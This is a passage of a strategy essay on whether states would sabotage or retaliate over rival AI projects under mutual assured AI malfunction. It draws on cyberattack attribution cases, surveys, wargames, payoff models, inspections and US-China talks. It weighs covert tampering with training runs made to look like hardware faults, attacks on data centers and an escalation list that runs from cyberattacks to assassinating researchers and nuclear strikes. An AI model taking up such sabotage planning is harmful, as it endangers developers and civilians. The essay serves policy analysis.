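| Viasat's satellite network, February 2022 | Russia | Two and a half months |
| SolarWinds software, discovered December 2020 | Russia | Four months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | Seven months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Nearly eight months |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Russia | 32 months |

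In four of the six cases, an attacker three months from finishing its own AI project would have finished before anyone accused it. The SolarWinds hackers had been sending out infected updates for about nine months before anyone caught them.

However, officials often know who carried out an attack before they say so publicly. About two weeks after the ceremony, American intelligence officials told reporters that Russia was behind the Olympics attack. A government planning to retaliate in secret would not need to wait for a public accusation.

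Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that even after a state identifies a rival in its networks, it often cannot tell whether the rival is spying, preparing for a later attack, sending a warning or about to strike. AI developers would face this problem constantly, because a rival has good reason to break in just to steal model weights.

### Why a failed training run can look like an accident

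Large training runs often go wrong. Of the 419 unexpected failures that interrupted the training of Llama 3, Meta traced six to hardware that had returned wrong answers without reporting an error. When Google trained PaLM, a large language model it described in 2022, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) jumped about 20 times. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. If a saboteur had caused one more jump, the engineers might have treated it the same way.

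A finished model that performs worse than expected is also weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose analysts initially saw a 5% chance of tampering, and that 10% of normal training runs and 90% of sabotaged ones produce disappointing models. A disappointing model then raises the chance of sabotage to only 32%. If a particular rival would be behind 70% of such attacks, the chance that it caused this failure is less than one in four. Few governments would retaliate on those odds. They might look harder for the cause, though, and finding malicious code would confirm that there had been an attack.

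A government might also mistake an accident for sabotage, especially if it expected to be attacked. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes a similar danger in a military crisis, when a state could mistake a rival's spying for preparation for a cyberattack and strike first. Retaliating for an accident would look to the other side like an unprovoked attack.

### What victims have done

States have responded differently to attacks on their nuclear programs. Israel announced its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor the next day, so Iraq knew who was responsible. But Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. It complained to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned the raid, and began its secret weapons program. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, but it was trying to draw Israel into that war and split the coalition against Iraq, so the missiles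 are poor evidence of delayed revenge for Osirak.

Syria also knew who had bombed its reactor in September 2007. It complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, but it denied there had been a reactor and soon cleared the site. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Israeli officials have said they kept quiet so President Bashar al-Assad would feel less pressure to respond.

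Syria had another reason to stay silent, since complaining about the loss of a reactor would have meant admitting that it had built one in secret. A state that had promised not to race for superintelligence would be in a similar position if a rival sabotaged its hidden project. It could not justify retaliation without revealing that it had broken its promise.

Iran responded to Stuxnet with cyberattacks on other targets. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged in November 2010 that malware had caused problems in some centrifuges. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with flooding the websites of 46 banks and other financial companies with traffic, starting in late 2011. In August 2012 malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. In a 2013 briefing leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency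 described the attacks on banks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear program. But Western countries were tightening sanctions on Iranian banks and oil at the time, so Stuxnet was probably not the only reason.

Iran has also responded to sabotage by expanding the program under attack. An explosion cut power at Natanz in April 2021. Iran blamed Israel the next day, and a day later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. That enrichment produced the stockpile that worried inspectors four years later. A state whose AI project was sabotaged could likewise drop any limits it had accepted on its research.

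Iran responded more forcefully in June 2025. It began firing ballistic missiles at Israel on the first day of the bombing and launched more than 500 over 12 days, killing about 30 people. Its response to the United States was far milder. The day after American bombers struck its enrichment plants, Iran gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. Iranian officials said the number of missiles matched the number of bombs the Americans had dropped. A truce began the following day. In the 2026 war, Iran retaliated against Amazon's data centers after only three days, in what The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

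These few cases suggest that covert sabotage is less likely than open bombing to bring a military response. But Iraq's restraint after an open attack shows that the victim's circumstances matter too. The attackers also presumably preferred to strike when they expected a weak response. Iraq and Syria could do much less harm to Israel than the United States and China could do to each other, so their restraint does not show that either superpower would refrain from retaliating after losing its leading AI project.

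### What the public would support

An elected government might find it harder to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a bombing that did the same damage. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment that they describe in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market. Each person read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. The researchers also varied how much harm the attack did, so that they could compare responses to different kinds of attack that did the same damage.

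When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with airstrikes depended on how the attacker had done it:

| How the attacker killed thousands of people | Support for airstrikes in return |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may not be able to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since they have never seen one. Attackers are also harder to identify online, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply might come days later. The attack may also be less frightening because it involves no bombs or bullets.

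Even so, 42% is probably enough support for a president who wanted to launch airstrikes. But those respondents were reacting to thousands of deaths, and sabotaging a training run might kill nobody. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a research article on how covertness affects support for retaliation, cites earlier studies which found that people support retaliation for cyberattacks that cause casualties but prefer restraint after election interference. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed news reports of attacks on infrastructure to people in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found strong support for retaliation against cyberattacks only when the attacks were lethal.

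The SolarWinds hack is a closer comparison to the sabotage of an AI company, because it was a serious breach that physically hurt nobody. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports a survey in which only 48% of Americans said they had seen some or a lot of news about it. Of those, 39% supported a cyberattack in response. Among the women surveyed, 50% supported sanctions, 27% a cyberattack and 13% a physical response.

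Doubt about the attacker's identity reduces support for retaliation further. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between responses to attacks that differed in several ways, including how sure investigators were of the attacker's identity. People were less willing to retaliate when attribution was uncertain, especially when the suspect was an ally rather than a rival. An American president could therefore probably win support for retaliating against China on weaker evidence than against France. A third state could exploit this by sabotaging an American project and leaving clues that pointed to China.

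Surveys of Americans are a poor guide to what the Chinese government would do. They may matter little even to the U.S. response if the U.S. government keeps the sabotage secret, because it could then respond secretly without seeking public support.

### What players do in wargames

In wargames, officials and other players have mostly been cautious about using cyberattacks. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, which Schneider wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, reviews games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. They were surprisingly reluctant to use cyber weapons, even as the crisis grew into armed conflict. Kreps and Schneider's article on the survey says wargames suggest that American decision-makers are more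 likely to ignore a cyberattack of any severity than to answer it with military force.

The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described another set of games and a follow-up survey of 800 people recruited online. In the games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. In the survey, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred an escalatory offensive cyber operation.

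Tantalus, a larger game designed by Booth and Reddie's team, gives more direct evidence about deterrence. Each player chooses an action, hears any threats from the other players, and can then change the action before it takes effect. Researchers can therefore see when a threat has stopped an attack, which is almost impossible in real life because nobody knows whether a state that held back had ever intended to attack.

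Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats of retaliation were about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned physical one. But players made them far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, as if they regarded such attacks as inevitable. Threats to retaliate with a cyberattack worked less well than nuclear threats.

These results suggest that threats can deter hackers if someone makes them, which is encouraging for a state that wants to protect its AI program. They are less encouraging for a state that plans to rely on reciprocal sabotage, because that would often mean threatening a cyberattack. A threat in a game is also easier to believe than a threat to go to war over a real data center.

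#### When a small attack could set off a large one

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the danger of a cyberattack depends on relations between the two countries. In calm times, a cyberattack can act as a "pressure release", because it lets a government hit back without using its armed forces. If both sides already expect a war, the same attack may start or worsen one, a reversal they call the "escalation inversion". Sabotage of an AI project years before anyone was close to superintelligence might therefore provoke little response, while identical sabotage during a crisis over Taiwan could look like the start of an invasion.

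*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who had access to the enemy's systems and became overconfident, which encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. A saboteur who trusted its hackers too much might similarly overestimate how safely it could disable a rival's AI.

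*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that research on real conflicts has also found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. But none of those conflicts was a crisis between two nuclear powers of similar strength in which cyberattacks played a part, as the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out. It warns against assuming that cyberattacks would calm such a crisis or even leave it no worse. The earlier attacks also did not disable anything that the victim believed would decide which country dominated the world.

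### The advice to rehearse

American strategists have begun to consider sabotaging a Chinese project as well as protecting their own. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers what a state might do if its rival were about to reach artificial general intelligence first. Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, writes that the state could sabotage its rival's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026).

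Stokes suggests that a sabotaged state might not retaliate, and the wargames and surveys give this some support. His account of Chinese policy may support it too. He writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community and may never be. A government that regarded AGI as one goal among several would have less reason to risk a war over a delayed training run. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. If the sabotaged state's leaders agreed, they could tolerate a delay of a few months.

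Both points could stop being true during the attack. American sabotage might convince Beijing that AGI was more important than it had thought, since the United States was willing to attack China to prevent it.

Stokes recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also discusses bombing Chinese data centers, and says officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. The exercise would be most useful if it continued after the attack and made the players representing China decide how to respond. American officials might learn that an operation they considered limited did not look limited to the Chinese side.

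Other think tanks have run exercises on parts of this question. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and the players have to recommend a response to the president. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate China's past behavior well, but China has never lost its best AI project to an American attack.

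### Putting numbers on the reply

Delaney has estimated how a confrontation might go if China were the saboteur and the United States the victim. He gives three successive steps probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the previous step has happened. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of the outcome MAIM predicts, in which American AI slows down and the United States does not fight to prevent it. The chances of the other outcomes can be calculated from the same estimates.

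| What happens | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect American superintelligence to disempower it | 30% | 30% |
| China expects this but does not delay American AI by six months or more | 70% × 40% | 28% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States backs down | 70% × 60% × 60% | 25% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down | 70% × 60% × 40% | 17% |

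On these figures, there is a 42% chance that China seriously sabotages American AI. The 17% in the last row is not quite the chance of American retaliation, because the United States could refuse to back down without attacking anyone, by moving its work to better-protected sites. It could also retaliate in a limited way and then negotiate.

The total is sensitive to small changes in Delaney's three estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39% for MAIM's outcome, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The estimates also depend on one another. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response. If a believable pledge of retaliation halved the chance that a fearful China attacked, from 60% to 30%, the overall chance of serious sabotage would fall from 42% to 21%.

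Delaney gives several reasons to expect the United States to back down. Voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a decisive advantage in AI, and a settlement that left both countries standing would still give Washington most of what it wanted. But giving in could look weak, and hawks might win the argument. China has also issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might think it was bluffing. China could make a settlement easier by limiting its own AI. Delaney thinks that if China kept racing while sabotaging the Americans, it would probably provoke them to escalate.

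### Why the first attack would probably be a quiet one

Delaney lists the attacks China might make on American AI in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers.
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace to China, such as paying American criminals to cut cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centers and the power grid.
5. Small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
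6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods further down the list. Cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between states, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with all existing practice. He also expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would give both sides time to negotiate before a full war and show Washington how seriously China took the matter. But if Washington mistook an attack for a hardware fault, the attack would delay an American project without serving as a warning.

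An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation therefore has good reason to start with the methods that are hardest to detect. The following probabilities are invented to illustrate how much detection and attribution matter.

| Attack | Victim notices | Victim identifies the attacker | Victim then retaliates | Overall chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet tampering with a training run | 50% | 60% | 40% | 12% |
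| Cyberattack that shuts down a data center | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Missile strike on a data center | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

By George's rule of thumb, the missile strike is a bad idea if the attacker's expected losses exceed about a ninth of its gain. Expected losses must exceed 2.3 times the gain to deter the cyberattack, and seven times the gain to deter the quiet tampering. A threat that reliably prevents missile strikes could thus leave a rival free to tamper with training runs, which can delay the victim longer than the loss of a data center.

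Secrecy is harder to maintain in a long campaign. If the victim has a 30% chance of discovering each act of tampering, and the chances are independent, it has a 76% chance of discovering at least one of four. It may then re-examine earlier failures that it had blamed on faulty chips. A state that needs only one delay to overtake the leader can risk a single covert attack, but a state that wants to keep a rival from superintelligence for years has to risk discovery repeatedly.

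## Whether deterrence by denial is stable without a guarantee of retaliation

A government risks little by sabotaging a rival if it expects the rival to miss the attack or let it pass. MAIM's defenders accept this because they want states to feel free to disable a project that is about to win. But the same freedom lets a lagging state attack a leader that isn't racing. The temptation to do so depends on how much one successful attack would gain, which in turn depends on how far behind the attacker is.

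### How far ahead the United States is

By one late-2026 measure, China was about three months behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with the best ones that companies sell access to. As of December 3, the strongest downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out on November 4. It grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese release, so the estimate isn't precise to the week.

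Other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, which matters directly for sabotage.

All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true lead is longer. Planners in Beijing know what their own developers have in private but can only estimate what the Americans have. They might reasonably consider both a three-month lead and a seven-month lead.

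### What one successful attack would be worth

The earlier condition for a worthwhile attack can be rearranged as

*sV* > *I* + *rD*.

In words, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of the setback exceeds the cost of attacking plus the chance of retaliation times its harm. The leads below come from the estimates above, and the other numbers are invented.

Suppose a Chinese attack on the leading American AI program has a 50% chance of succeeding, and success sets the program back six months. Each month gained on the program is worth 1 unit to China, and taking the lead is worth another 10. China loses 1 unit by attacking and would lose another 20 from retaliation.

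| American lead | After a six-month setback | Value of the setback | Average gain from attacking | Sabotage pays if the chance of retaliation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | China leads by 3 months | 16 | 8 | Below 35% |
| 7 months | China trails by 1 month | 6 | 3 | Below 10% |

The same attack reverses a three-month lead but only shortens a seven-month one. The previous section's illustrative chances of retaliation were 12% for quiet tampering, 30% for a cyberattack that shuts down a data center and 90% for a missile strike. If all three methods worked equally well, tampering and the cyberattack would be worth the risk against the three-month lead. None would be worth it against the seven-month lead, though tampering would come close. A close race is therefore more dangerous, at least when the state that is behind is considering sabotage.

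If the chance of retaliation is zero, *D* drops out of the condition, however severe the threatened retaliation. Only the cost and difficulty of the attack then protect the leader. The difficulty may be considerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have done severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. But without the risk of retaliation, an attack can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Against a three-month lead, an attack with a one-in-ten chance of success still brings an average gain of 1.6 for a cost of 1.

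China might gain less than the table suggests, because some of its progress depends on American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) write that Chinese developers benefit from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down, and the same question applies to sabotage. If a third of China's progress came from these sources and stopped when American work did, China would make only four months of progress during a six-month American standstill and would end up one month ahead instead of three. If the share were half, the two countries would be level. The real effect would probably be more gradual, since Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on the market.

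China would also have trouble keeping its lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If the restored American program advanced 25% faster than the Chinese one, it would make up a three-month deficit in a year. Unless China could turn its lead into a lasting advantage within that year, it would have risked war for a temporary one.

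### Deterring opportunists without protecting a race

The condition applies whether or not the victim was racing, but setting back a racing victim is worth more to the attacker. A government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent dominance has far more reason to attack than one that only wants to be ahead. Suppose stopping a real bid for dominance is worth 50 units to the attacker, and overtaking a restrained leader is worth 16.

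An attempt to stop the bid with a 50% chance of success brings an average gain of 25. Retaliation that does 20 units of harm cannot deter the attempt, even if it is certain, because the attacker's total expected loss is only 21. The same retaliation deters the opportunist once its probability exceeds 35%. Moderate and fairly likely retaliation could therefore protect a state that holds back while leaving its rivals willing to stop one that races, which would reduce the conflict between deterring racing and deterring sabotage.

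A nuclear threat would be much harder to fit into this gap. If nuclear retaliation would do 10,000 units of harm, its probability has to be above 0.07% to deter the opportunist and below 0.24% to keep rivals willing to stop a race. No government can adjust its credibility that finely. Reciprocal sabotage or an embargo would be more useful than a larger threat, provided the attacker had enough to lose.

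The gap closes if overtaking the leader would itself bring dominance. The opportunist's prize is then also worth 50, and no level of retaliation deters the opportunist without also deterring a state that attacks in self-defense. This is most likely near the end of a race, when a few months might decide the outcome.

### Whether it is safe to wait

In the cases so far, the attacker wanted something. Schelling's householder and burglar want nothing from each other, but either might shoot for fear that the other will shoot first. In Schelling's model, a state should wait as long as *P*, the chance that its rival is about to attack, is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of surprise.

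Years before superintelligence, *h* should be small, because the victim can still retaliate and both sides end up roughly where they would have been if they had attacked at the same time. A sabotage standoff would produce plenty of bad rumors, but neither side would have to act on them. A state in this position has no guaranteed retaliation like a nuclear second strike, but it has little reason to rush to attack.

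Going first becomes more valuable if the attack also weakens the victim's reply. That could happen if the victim's hackers relied on the models it had just lost, or if the attacker had closed off its own networks beforehand. Going first could also become more valuable with the victim's forces untouched, if their reply would come too late to matter. For example, the attacker might be three weeks from a decisive lead when the victim needs two months to organize a reply. In either case *h* might rise to 0.9, and a 10% chance of being attacked would be enough to justify striking first.

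Each government's fear of attack can then increase the other's. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that its rival will attack regardless of what it does. That risk alone is below the 10% threshold, so the government would wait. But it also sees a 10% chance that a rival with no such plan has misread something, perhaps an unexplained break-in, and is about to attack out of fear. The combined chance is 14.5%, which is enough to strike first. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives it more reason to fear an attack. If *h* were 0.5, the same doubts would leave both governments far below the threshold.

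A leader that fears sabotage can also hurry to finish. If it faces a 10% chance of a disabling attack each month, its project has a 53% chance of finishing before it is disabled if it needs six more months, and a 73% chance if it needs three. A developer that could save three months by skipping safety tests would have a strategic reason to skip them, although MAIM is meant to discourage this kind of haste.

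*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that the stability of a sabotage standoff depends mainly on how well states can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and how long a breakout takes. In Schelling's terms, better visibility lowers *P* when nobody is preparing to attack. A longer breakout time lowers *h*, because even a slow reply arrives in time. The paper also recommends avoiding large jumps in the severity of responses and giving states clear ways to de-escalate. Both would help a government that had misread an accident to back down before doing something irreversible.

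### When there is a next time

Repetition offers another source of restraint. In the earlier one-round game, each state got 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual sabotage, but could get 4 by sabotaging alone. Now let the states play it repeatedly, and let each one hold back until it catches the other cheating, after which it sabotages in every later round. A state that cheats gains 1 immediately. If its victim catches it, it loses 1 in every round that follows, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Write *δ* for the chance that the race continues into another round and *q* for the chance that the victim notices the sabotage and traces it. The expected later loss is *qδ* / (1 − *δ*), so holding back pays as long as

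*δ* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*).

If the victim traces every attack, restraint holds when there is at least an even chance of another round. If it traces only 30% of attacks, as in the previous section's example of quiet tampering, that chance has to be at least 77%. If it never traces any, restraint fails no matter how likely another round is.

A round here is the time a victim needs to investigate and respond. Suppose this takes six months and the race is equally likely to end in any given month. If the race will last two more years on average, there is a 78% chance that it will still be going when the response comes, which is just enough to restrain a state that expects to escape detection 70% of the time. If the race will last only six more months on average, the chance falls to 37%, and restraint fails even with perfect attribution. Responding within a month would raise the chance to 85%, but a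 victim that responds so quickly may not yet know whom to punish.

Restraint also fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can later punish sabotage committed in that round, so both commit it. Since they will do so anyway, they have nothing to lose by sabotaging each other in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments will not know in advance when someone will reach superintelligence, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But a government that thinks one successful attack would win the race is treating the current round as the last.

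Accidents are another problem because they can look like sabotage. If 5% of rounds contain such an accident, the chance of at least one over ten rounds is 40%, and a policy of permanent retaliation would turn it into a permanent feud. A state could instead retaliate for two rounds and then stop. If every attack is traced, this deters its rival as long as the chance of each further round is at least 62%. If only 30% of attacks are traced, two rounds of retaliation are never enough, because a cheater gains 1 and can expect to lose at most 0.6. A state that cannot reliably trace attacks therefore has to choose between retaliation too brief to deter and retaliation long enough that a hardware fault could start a feud.

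### Hardening and the 1972 treaty

A state that doubts it could retaliate may try to make sabotage fail instead. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a related choice in the 1960s, when both were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. If either could protect its cities, the other's surviving missiles would no longer deter it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Both countries could still harden their silos and hide their submarines, which protected the weapons they would retaliate with but left their cities exposed. This was possible because the weapons and the cities were separate targets in different places.

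An AI program has no such division. Rivals deter racing by threatening the same data centers that its owner needs to protect from unprovoked attack. In the earlier example, a state does better to race if its project has more than a 25% chance of surviving sabotage. But if there is no threat of retaliation, a rival that sabotages that state when it leads by three months gains 16 units if the attack succeeds and loses 1 unit either way. Attacking is therefore worthwhile unless the project has at least about a 94% chance of surviving, and with that much protection the state would do better to race.

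Without a credible threat of retaliation, deterrence by denial can keep a state from racing only by leaving it open to attack when it doesn't race. Such a threat would remove this tradeoff. If the state's project is kept at just under a 25% chance of surviving an attack, attacking it brings an opportunist about 12 units. Retaliation that does 20 units of harm deters this attack once it is more than about 55% likely. It does not deter rivals from stopping a real bid for dominance, because that would bring them more than 37 units at the same odds.

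MAIM's proponents deal with the conflict by asking states to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of hardening could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja are more flexible and object to hardening that other states could see as "a drastic escalation". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines.

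States could probably verify a ban on bunkers, because satellites can detect large excavations and a buried data center still has to release its heat. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also relied on satellites. In 1983 they revealed a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. That delay probably did little harm, since one radar could not defend a country, but six years would be far too long in an AI race that might end within a year or two. Bunkers are slow to build, though, so rivals would have time to object or attack before one opened.

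A treaty could hardly limit cybersecurity in the same way. Satellites cannot detect it, and companies need it against ordinary criminals. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download this model, so no AI company could safely agree to leave its networks weak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a sabotage standoff requires security strong enough to keep non-state actors out but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's projects. The range of security levels that meets both conditions will probably narrow as cheap models give criminals some of the abilities of intelligence agencies.

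States might do better to agree on what each may protect. They could allow backups of released models and well-guarded sites for everyday AI services, but leave the largest training sites exposed. After an attack, a state that had held back would then keep most of what it valued, while one that had raced would still risk losing its project. This would come closest to the Cold War combination of protected missile silos and undefended cities. The weakness is that chips serving users can be switched to research, which in the earlier example cut a 12-month setback to 3.2 months. The agreement would also have to keep the protected sites from joining a large training run, perhaps by limiting the capacity of the cables between them.

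### What inspectors could and could not replace

Inspections might make a guarantee of retaliation less necessary by showing each government that the other isn't racing. The history of nuclear testing suggests this could be hard. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Moscow saw inspections as an opportunity for spying. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

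Daley considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run office would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask for access when something looked wrong. Each state could continue developing AI with less fear of a surprise.

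Such warning would reduce the pressure to strike first. It would do less to prevent opportunistic sabotage, and could make it worse. Daley draws on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to check compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit later. For example, an inspector who confirms where a training run is taking place also learns where to attack it. In the example with a three-month lead, if inspections raised the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 75%, the attacker's average gain would rise from 8 to 12, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack would rise from 35% to 55%.

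Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is complying. Unlike a human inspector, the AI could be deleted afterward, along with what it had seen. Each government would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI. Even learning only that a site is training a powerful model would help a saboteur.

Inspections would also have to be frequent. Three evenly spaced visits a year would leave four months between them, which is longer than a three-month lead. Continuous records from the chips would be faster, but they would cover only chips that both sides knew about.

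Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile. They think enforcement would have to be very strong in this case and might have to respond even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals for it beyond severe economic sanctions. A victim of sabotage could likewise learn more from inspections about what had happened, but would still need some way to hurt the attacker.

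Tamper-evident records meant to show that a state had not trained a forbidden model might also show that someone had interfered with a permitted one. If the records raised the share of attacks that a victim could trace from 30% to 60%, the minimum chance of another round needed for repeated play to restrain a rival would fall from 77% to 63%.

The biggest obstacle may be getting both countries to join. Daley thinks warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to give its rivals notice. Inspections are therefore easiest to agree on when a sabotage standoff is already fairly stable, and hardest when a lead seems decisive and the fear of attack is greatest.

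### A switch that stops both programs

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest a "joint off-switch", a means for several states to disable AI projects together, but do not describe how it would work. If each government could switch off the other's program, the switch would only make sabotage easier. A switch that let either government stop both programs at once could not be used to overtake a rival, as hacking could, because a state three months behind would still be three months behind after a six-month pause. A government that feared where the race was going could also use it without having to trust its rival to stop too.

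Retaliation would in effect be automatic, because a state that used the switch to stop a rival's program would also stop its own. But this protects only against attacks made with the switch, so a state that wanted to get ahead would hack its rival instead.

To close this gap, the two governments could agree that proven sabotage of one program would pause both. The pause would apply even if the victim had lost its hackers along with its data centers, so it is the closest an agreement could come to guaranteeing retaliation. But an outsider with little AI of its own to lose, such as Russia, could then halt both programs by attacking one. Requiring proof of who was responsible would delay the pause, but without that requirement, a few faulty chips might be mistaken for sabotage and stop both programs.

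A leader would also hesitate to accept a switch that its rival could use just before the leader built superintelligence, and then use again, because the lagging state would have a permanent veto. MAIM's proponents may want this, but it gives the leader a motive to keep some chips out of the system or find a way around the switch, which would be another form of hardening. The pause would be dependable only if inspectors kept checking that the switch worked and that it covered nearly all of each country's large clusters.

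### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of this. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

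These commitments do not limit what either country may train, and they do not rule out sabotage. The incident channel is the most relevant part. If a large American training run failed for unknown reasons, officials could ask Beijing about it before deciding how to respond. They would learn little from a denial, since a guilty government would deny it too. But an innocent one could offer evidence, such as records from a Chinese server that a third country had used to disguise its attack. A victim could also use the channel to warn an attacker that it had found the malicious code and expected the campaign to stop.

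Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled between them. The hotline made misunderstandings less dangerous, but both governments kept building submarines that could retaliate after a first strike. A similar hotline for AI would help most with the fear of attack and least with a rival that had calmly decided sabotage was worthwhile.

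In the 1972 treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. The United States and China could likewise promise not to sabotage data centers that were open to inspection, which would give both a reason to declare them. A government would be unwise to rely on that promise unless it could detect and punish violations.
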